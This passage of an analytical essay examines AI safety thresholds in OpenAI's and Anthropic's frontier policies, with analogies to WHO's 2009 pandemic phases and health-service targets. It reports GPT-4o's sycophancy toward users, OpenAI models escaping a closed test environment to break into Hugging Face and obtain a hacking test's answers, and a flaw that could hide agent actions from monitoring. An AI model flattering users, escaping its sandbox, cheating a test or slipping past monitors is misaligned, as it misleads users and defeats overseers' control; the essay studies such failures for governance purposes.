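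OpenAI's release process had several stages but no test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work hadn't become part of the process. The update did well on the existing behaviour tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

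No threshold covered the harm. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published ten days earlier deals with the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it that could stop a release. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.

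It is less clear whether the thresholds caused the neglect. OpenAI admits that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and less formal than the one for its tracked risks. The thresholds could have crowded out other work, but the company could also have simply started with the gravest dangers. OpenAI gives another reason, that a year earlier it had seen far fewer people turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

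The final decision fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, with user approval as the measured task. OpenAI could count how many people liked the update but had no such measure of its testers' unease. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can overrule a judgement because of a number, but weak evidence that danger thresholds make it do so.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy afterwards. It also promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could stop a release, even if the evidence was only indirect or a matter of judgement. The new tests should catch another model that flatters its users. The promise is more relevant to problems that nobody has named yet, but it is easier to break, because OpenAI can always decide that its testers' unease wasn't serious enough.

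### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They got out of their closed test environment, onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, where they accessed the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

OpenAI had listed cybersecurity as a danger and was already treating GPT-5.6 as High. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune on a dispute over whether the incident also showed a Critical capability. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold on a plain reading of the framework. But he noted that the Critical level refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones in this case may not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't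 answer Fortune's question about this and said a review was under way.

The framework describes something close to what happened. In its entry for High cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model that can get around the company's restrictions and monitoring, and work alone for long periods, could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The entry calls for safeguards against misaligned models when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, but it's unclear whether a test counts as large-scale internal use.

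The list may also have affected when OpenAI applied safeguards. The 2025 framework moved long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, from its main list to its list for further research. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected at the time that autonomy was developing quickly and belonged at the top level. In February 2026 some safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company replied that these safeguards were needed only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said this model hadn't shown. A capability with no threshold of its own had therefore become a condition for using a safeguard. Nolan notes that the models in July reportedly ran on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition.

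It is still hard to blame the list of capability thresholds for the incident. The gap that OpenAI has described in most detail is in its monitoring. OpenAI wrote in August that it had focused its monitoring on the internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier training runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. It hadn't monitored all other uses of models with tools, and Constantin reported that the model that escaped wasn't monitored at all. OpenAI did neglect what wasn't on a list, but that was a list of activities to monitor, drawn up separately from the capability thresholds. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so the company had a reason to be selective with or without a Preparedness Framework.

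Another, simpler explanation is that people overlooked warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These signs concerned hacking, the danger OpenAI was testing for, so a list that directs attention to hacking can't easily explain why people overlooked them.

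OpenAI has since extended its monitoring considerably.

| | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | Mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs |
| August 2026 | All tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all other tool use by Astra |
| October 2026 | Every test and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal traffic from its programming tool Codex, and most uses of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking |

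The new system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If it raises an alert at the highest level, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic used the same burden of proof for Opus 4, but applied it to months of testing rather than minutes of behaviour. Monitoring behaviour also depends less on predicting which capability will matter, because an alert can be about any unauthorised action, whatever skill made it possible.

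OpenAI also now isolates its test environments more strictly. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face. But the engineers knew which incident they had to catch. A better test came in September, when a model in another restricted environment reached the live internet. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later.

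The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also discovered a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So July's attack was not isolated, and OpenAI learned how common such activity was only after it went back and looked.

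### Does worry about one risk displace another?

A broader version of the charge is that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, for instance by repeating human biases. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025. They showed participants headlines about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about the present harms to begin with.

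This is good evidence against a simple form of crowding out, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because the experiments tested public concern after people had read some headlines, and nobody in them had to divide a budget. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but an engineer can't spend the same hour working on both.

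They do make one route to crowding out less likely. If voters kept caring about present harms, politicians would still have a reason to regulate them, and companies a reason to prevent them. But this helps only with harms the public has heard of, and few ChatGPT users could have asked for a test of sycophancy before April 2025.

As the health service example suggests, researchers could study budgets directly by comparing the hours that companies spend on a risk before and after it joins or leaves a list, and by looking at companies that never listed it. One risk they could study is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its main list in 2025. But a company may drop a risk because its staff have already lost interest, so a later fall in effort wouldn't prove that the change to the list was the cause. Companies would also have to open their records, which the English health service did only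 in part even though it is publicly funded.

### Searching for unlisted risks

The obvious remedy is to make somebody responsible for looking for harms that are not on the list. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also asks signatories to search for other serious risks from their models, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

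OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a step for identifying systemic risks, and its risk tiers cover the Code's four named risks. That may be reasonable if the identification step found nothing else as serious. But it shows how easily a company's detailed work can return to the named risks even when the company has promised to look further.

A search for harms that no threshold names has no clear end, unlike a set of biological tests, because nobody can think of everything that might go wrong. If the search takes staff time and delays a release, managers will want to end it early, and they can always say it went on long enough.

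Borrowing a method from biologists, who use it to estimate animal populations, would help a little. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 12 risks and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The teams have found 16 different risks, so about four are probably still missing and another search might be worthwhile. If both teams had found nine of the same risks, the estimated total would have been about 13, which is how many they would already have found. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Two teams from the same company, with the same training and reading, would tend to miss the same risks, so the true total could be much higher than the estimate. It would make sense to choose a second team with a different background.

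An open search is also hard to audit. An inspector can check that a company ran a test and what the score was, but a document that lists thirty possible risks and dismisses them all might come from months of careful work or from one afternoon. Bevan and Hood quote a description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they give people a reason to investigate rather than an answer. If a regulator uses the number of risks found to measure how well a company searched, companies will produce long lists of trivial ones.

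The open search therefore depends a good deal on people who report problems that nobody asked them to measure. Bevan and Hood found one such case at St George's, a London health trust. In 2000 the trust twice reported poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and it stopped the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Bevan and Hood also feared that honest organisations would learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage when others manipulate their figures and keep their ratings.

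Developers can also prepare the model itself for situations that nobody has listed. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five general values, including honesty and care, partly to guide its models in unfamiliar situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI conceded its current models don't fully live up to these values. The earlier version already discouraged sycophancy, so general values need supporting tests as much as thresholds do.

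In both OpenAI cases, the company had signs of trouble before the harm. Testers had noticed that GPT-4o felt wrong, and OpenAI had evidence that its agents were leaving their test environments weeks before they reached Hugging Face. A longer search for unlisted risks might not have helped much, because the company didn't give enough weight to the evidence it already had. An auditor can check how a company handles such evidence more easily than how thoroughly it searches for risks. The company would record each concern that staff raise, who decided what to do about it, and why. The auditor could then pick some of the concerns that managers had dismissed, talk to the people who raised them, and see whether anyone had looked into them before the release.

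## When and how to revise a threshold

After setting a threshold, people may learn that a test measures the wrong skill, that the danger is milder or worse than anyone expected, or that a promise has become harder to keep than it first looked. They can't correct these mistakes if nobody is allowed to change the threshold. But a threshold doesn't restrain a company that can change it whenever its own models reach it.

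Legal scholars discuss a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that they differ mainly in timing, because lawmakers work out what a rule requires in advance and a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, since every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable. Kaplow concluded that rules suit common, uniform conduct and standards suit rare, varied conduct. Each new frontier model differs from the last, so by this reasoning AI thresholds should mostly be standards. Anthropic moved toward standards in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests named in advance, and again in 2026, when it began asking for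 a strong safety argument instead of listing the safeguards for future levels. But Kaplow assumed that a court would apply the standard, whereas an AI company usually applies it to itself.

### The pandemic phases of 2009

The World Health Organization's (WHO) influenza plan had six phases, based on how far a new virus had spread. Phase 5 meant the virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant a second region also had outbreaks. Neither phase depended on how many infected people died. Planners at the time were worried about bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, so they had little reason to treat spread and severity separately.

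In April 2009 a new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States, and by the end of the month WHO had raised its pandemic alert to phase 5. At WHO's yearly assembly in May, governments including Britain's and Japan's asked it to consider severity before declaring phase 6. The advice was sensible, but the virus was about to meet the published criteria, and WHO would have had to explain why it was changing them just then. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO declared phase 6. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity.

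Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, however severe it was. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people and cancelled more than half the order.

Most people who caught the 2009 H1N1 flu virus had a mild illness. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. Many people therefore remember the pandemic as a false alarm, even though it was serious.

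In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO and national governments for wasting public money and frightening people unnecessarily, and the *BMJ* reported that experts who had helped write WHO's advice on flu drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. Critics noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics that mentioned "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and suspected that it had changed its definition to fit the virus. The formal criteria had never included severity, but anyone who had relied on the website had reason to feel misled.

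An independent committee reviewed the episode in 2011. It found no evidence that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions, and concluded that WHO had waited until the spread was undeniable before declaring phase 6. But it thought that the phases were needlessly complicated and that WHO had no consistent way to describe severity. It also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic.

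In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also stopped tying the phases to national action, so each country had to assess its own risk and choose its own response. This would have prevented the problem with the vaccine contracts, but it left governments without an automatic trigger. In January 2020 WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19, then its highest formal alarm. Many governments did little until March, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word no longer had any formal effect. In 2024 WHO's members agreed on a new top level, the "pandemic emergency", whose definition covers strain on health systems and social disruption as well as spread.

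WHO's criteria for declaring a pandemic should have included severity from the start. The organization could have added it in a quiet year without much controversy, but in May 2009 the same change would have looked like an attempt to avoid declaring a pandemic.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its RSP "a public commitment" and said it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic damage unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this wording and the promise to pause. Williams and Freund list other losses. Anthropic no longer promises to protect its models from theft by governments, and now only recommends such protection to the industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which would have required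 it to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

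The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has three main replacements for the old promises.

- The industry-wide recommendations set out what every developer should be able to show at each threshold. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

- Every three to six months, a Risk Report covers the company's public models and the riskier models that it uses only internally. Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rival models are just as dangerous. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, must approve the report.

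- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. These are explicitly not hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model over the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong safety argument or had lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both situations are likely to be rare, because several developers have similarly capable models and there is little public evidence about their safeguards.

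Karnofsky had pushed for these changes since February 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral source. Besides the grey zone and the pressure not to declare a threshold crossed, he blames how the company set its goals. Anthropic had asked what would make the risk low, without asking whether the company could achieve that. The goals for the next level were so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots that would probably waste effort or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to change.

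He accepts that a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause. He also thinks waiting until the last possible moment to drop the promise would have set a worse example for other companies.

### What the old thresholds achieved

Karnofsky says the old policy did get Anthropic to do things it wouldn't otherwise have done. His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen for weapons requests largely because the policy required strong protection.

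The harder part was getting different departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same protections. People in all these jobs had other priorities, and some didn't think the danger was serious, but they knew Anthropic had publicly promised these protections. Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why its protections met the standard. Staff who wanted to loosen a filter had to consider how the company would explain the change in the next edition of the report.

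This is one insider's account, and we can't compare the company with an otherwise identical one that had no policy. But the account is more believable because it is awkward for Karnofsky, who was arguing for removing the strictest part of a policy that had worked in this case.

The old policy combined a public goal with a threat to stop training, so its success doesn't show which of the two made staff cooperate. Karnofsky thinks staff responded mainly to the goal, which the company's leaders supported, and that missing it would have been embarrassing enough without the threat. If he is right, the Roadmap should work about as well, but it will be weaker if staff cooperated because they believed a launch depended on their cooperation.

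The Roadmap provides a little evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Missing the goal would not have triggered a pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met it on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged the result itself.

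### Was it ever a commitment?

Many people outside Anthropic thought the promise to pause was the main point of the policy. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Critics answered that if a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient, the promise is only a statement of intent.

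Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy's versions, which gives the critics some support.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest gap between rounds of tests, from three months to six | Its latest tests had been three days late |
| March 2025 | A promise to write the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | It launched its first model under ASL-3 less than two months later |
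| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | It switched on ASL-3 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | The lower threshold for automated research, and the promise to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said that testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests, and that the danger from novices didn't depend much on whether an employee could steal a model. These reasons may be good. People also tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first apply it, so honest revisions would cluster around the same dates as convenient ones.

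Some of Anthropic's changes went the other way. In April 2026 it let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. It had also begun publishing sabotage risk reports on its models without first deciding that the models had crossed the threshold that required them. The rewrite didn't weaken any protection already in place.

The history suggests that outsiders should have relied much less on the parts of the policy that hadn't yet required Anthropic to give anything up, though it doesn't show bad faith.

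### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic met its threshold for automated research. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic had revised this definition twice since February and admitted that it had been hard to make measurable.

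On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had decided it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published a system card saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about a trend and the system card was about a single model.

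The trend is hard to measure precisely. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. Anthropic could cross the threshold only by making a judgement about the future.

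The old policy would probably have required a pause at a similar threshold, because Anthropic couldn't have protected its models from governments in time. The new plan requires ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development, tests of whether Claude is aligned, and better searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic had started the security research by April and met the jailbreak goal in October, so reaching the threshold didn't require a sudden change of plan.

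Anthropic's decision may not have triggered a mandatory outside review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but Anthropic had based its decision on expected progress, not on a model it had already released. The company's separate plan for the threshold does include outside review. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied, but it could have done that work before setting the threshold.

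The main argument for the new policy is that it makes Anthropic more open about risk. But few members of the public read a prospectus, and Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was from August. Anthropic did say that more reports would follow, and METR had published its own findings five days earlier with the company's cooperation.

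Anthropic argues that strict limits should apply to every developer, and Williams and Freund thought this obliged it to campaign harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers that criticism. Anthropic's chief executive still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. If legislators adopted such limits, Anthropic couldn't revise them alone.

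### What each remedy costs

People who set thresholds can make them easier to revise honestly in several ways, none of them free.

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A stated probability | Readers who take a precaution for a prediction of disaster | Lawyers will object, and a guess may look more exact than it is |
| A review date | A threshold that survives through neglect | Staff time, and a delay if something changes the week after a review |
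| Conditions for retiring the threshold, written beforehand | Precautions that never end, and convenient excuses for ending them | Somebody has to pay for the evidence, and the conditions may rest on the same mistaken threat model |
| Graded responses | A choice between a halt and nothing, which tempts people to choose nothing | More lines to argue about, and steps small enough to ignore |
| An outside judge | A company that decides its own case | Time, secrets, and a search for qualified people without conflicts of interest |
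| A scored record of warnings | A reputation that rests on one famous case | Years of waiting, and a temptation to make easy predictions |

Grading doesn't help if the grades measure the wrong thing, as WHO's six grades did in 2009. Grading seems more promising where a company can tie a low-effort response to an early sign. Anthropic suggests it may add earlier or easier thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements, but it hasn't done so yet.

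An outside judge can check a company's public claims against private evidence. METR read the unredacted section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Zinner reports that it thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on the company's forecasts for future models, which matter most to a decision based on expectations. Independent judges are also scarce. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and that these employees could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the company.

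A record of past warnings takes longer to become useful than one might expect. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ someone gave and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a warner gives a 5% chance of harm on twenty occasions, a sceptic gives 0.1% each time, and harm follows once. The warner was exactly right about the frequency and the sceptic was wrong by a factor of fifty, but their scores are nearly the same, at 0.0475 and 0.0499. Scores would be more informative for predictions that resolve sooner and are less one-sided, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June. Anthropic's Roadmap has goals of this kind. However, the company said it had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the jailbreak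 goal, and nobody can score that without knowing what probability it meant.

A company could adopt every remedy in the table and still loosen a threshold the week before the threshold applied. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A notice period would fix this. A company could tighten a threshold immediately, but a looser one would apply only to models whose training began at least six months after publication. This would sometimes force a company to follow a rule that everyone agrees is wrong, so an outside judge might need the power to shorten the wait.

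Those who announce a threshold should also say what they will do if it passes without visible harm. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues made a similar point about climate change in *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019). After a UN report on 1.5 °C of warming, campaigners and journalists began saying that the world had 12 years left to act. Asayama and colleagues worried that once the deadline had passed, some people might decide that the scientists had raised a false alarm, and others might give up or turn to drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The harm from warming increases gradually, so cutting emissions will be as worthwhile the day after the deadline as the day before. Saying this from the start weakens a campaigner's slogan but leaves less to explain when the deadline passes.

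### A threshold rewritten

One example of a bare threshold is "a model that can significantly help novices make biological weapons needs stronger safeguards". A company could rewrite it as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threat model | One person or a small group with an undergraduate science degree makes and releases a known pathogen. The model helps them through laboratory steps at which they would otherwise fail. |
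| Crossing and retirement | We apply the safeguards unless a laboratory trial rules out that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. We lift them from a model if a later trial rules this out. |
| Probability | We think there is a 50% chance that each new model helps this much. If it does, the chance of a mass-casualty attack during a year on sale is 2% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. |
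| Expected false alarms | We expect to apply the safeguards to eight models this year. There is about a 98% chance that no attack will follow. We also expect better evidence to show that about four of the eight didn't help this much. |
| Response | While we can't rule the danger out, we filter requests about pathogens and monitor use. If a trial shows that the danger is real, we sell the model only to customers we have checked. |
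| Judge | An outside evaluator sees all the results and publishes an opinion within 30 days. |
| Review date | 1 December 2027. A looser threshold applies only to models whose training begins at least six months after we publish it. |
| If nothing happens | A year without an attack will tell us little about whether the models were dangerous. We will decide from the trials. |

Each model has a 1% chance (50% of 2%) of leading to an attack without safeguards and a 0.2% chance with them. With safeguards, the chance that none of the eight models leads to an attack is $0.998^8$, or about 98%. If an attack would cost $100 billion, reducing the risk by 0.8 percentage points a year is worth $800 million a year for each model, so safeguards costing $50 million a year would easily be justified even though nearly every warning would be a false alarm.

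The estimate that four of the eight models will turn out not to help is useful because researchers can test it without waiting for an attack. But models from the same year tend to be similar, so better evidence might show that all eight help or that none do.

Critics can only complain that the bare threshold is vague or alarmist, but they can challenge specific parts of the new one, for example by arguing that 2% is far too high or that the threat model leaves out trained scientists. The company can then change the disputed part and keep the rest.

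The condition for lifting the safeguards would be expensive to meet. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed with or without the model, as in Hong and colleagues' internet-only group. A trial would need roughly 900 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that the model doubles the success rate. Hong and colleagues recruited 153. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, the trial would cost more than $11 million. That is less than a quarter of what the safeguards cost for one model in a year, so the money might be well spent.

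Time is a bigger obstacle. Developers launched four new frontier models while the smaller trial was running, so they would probably release several more before a larger trial finished. The company could use the result to lift the safeguards from an old model, but probably not from its newest. It should explain this when it announces the threshold, so that customers don't expect it to remove the filters after a year without incidents.
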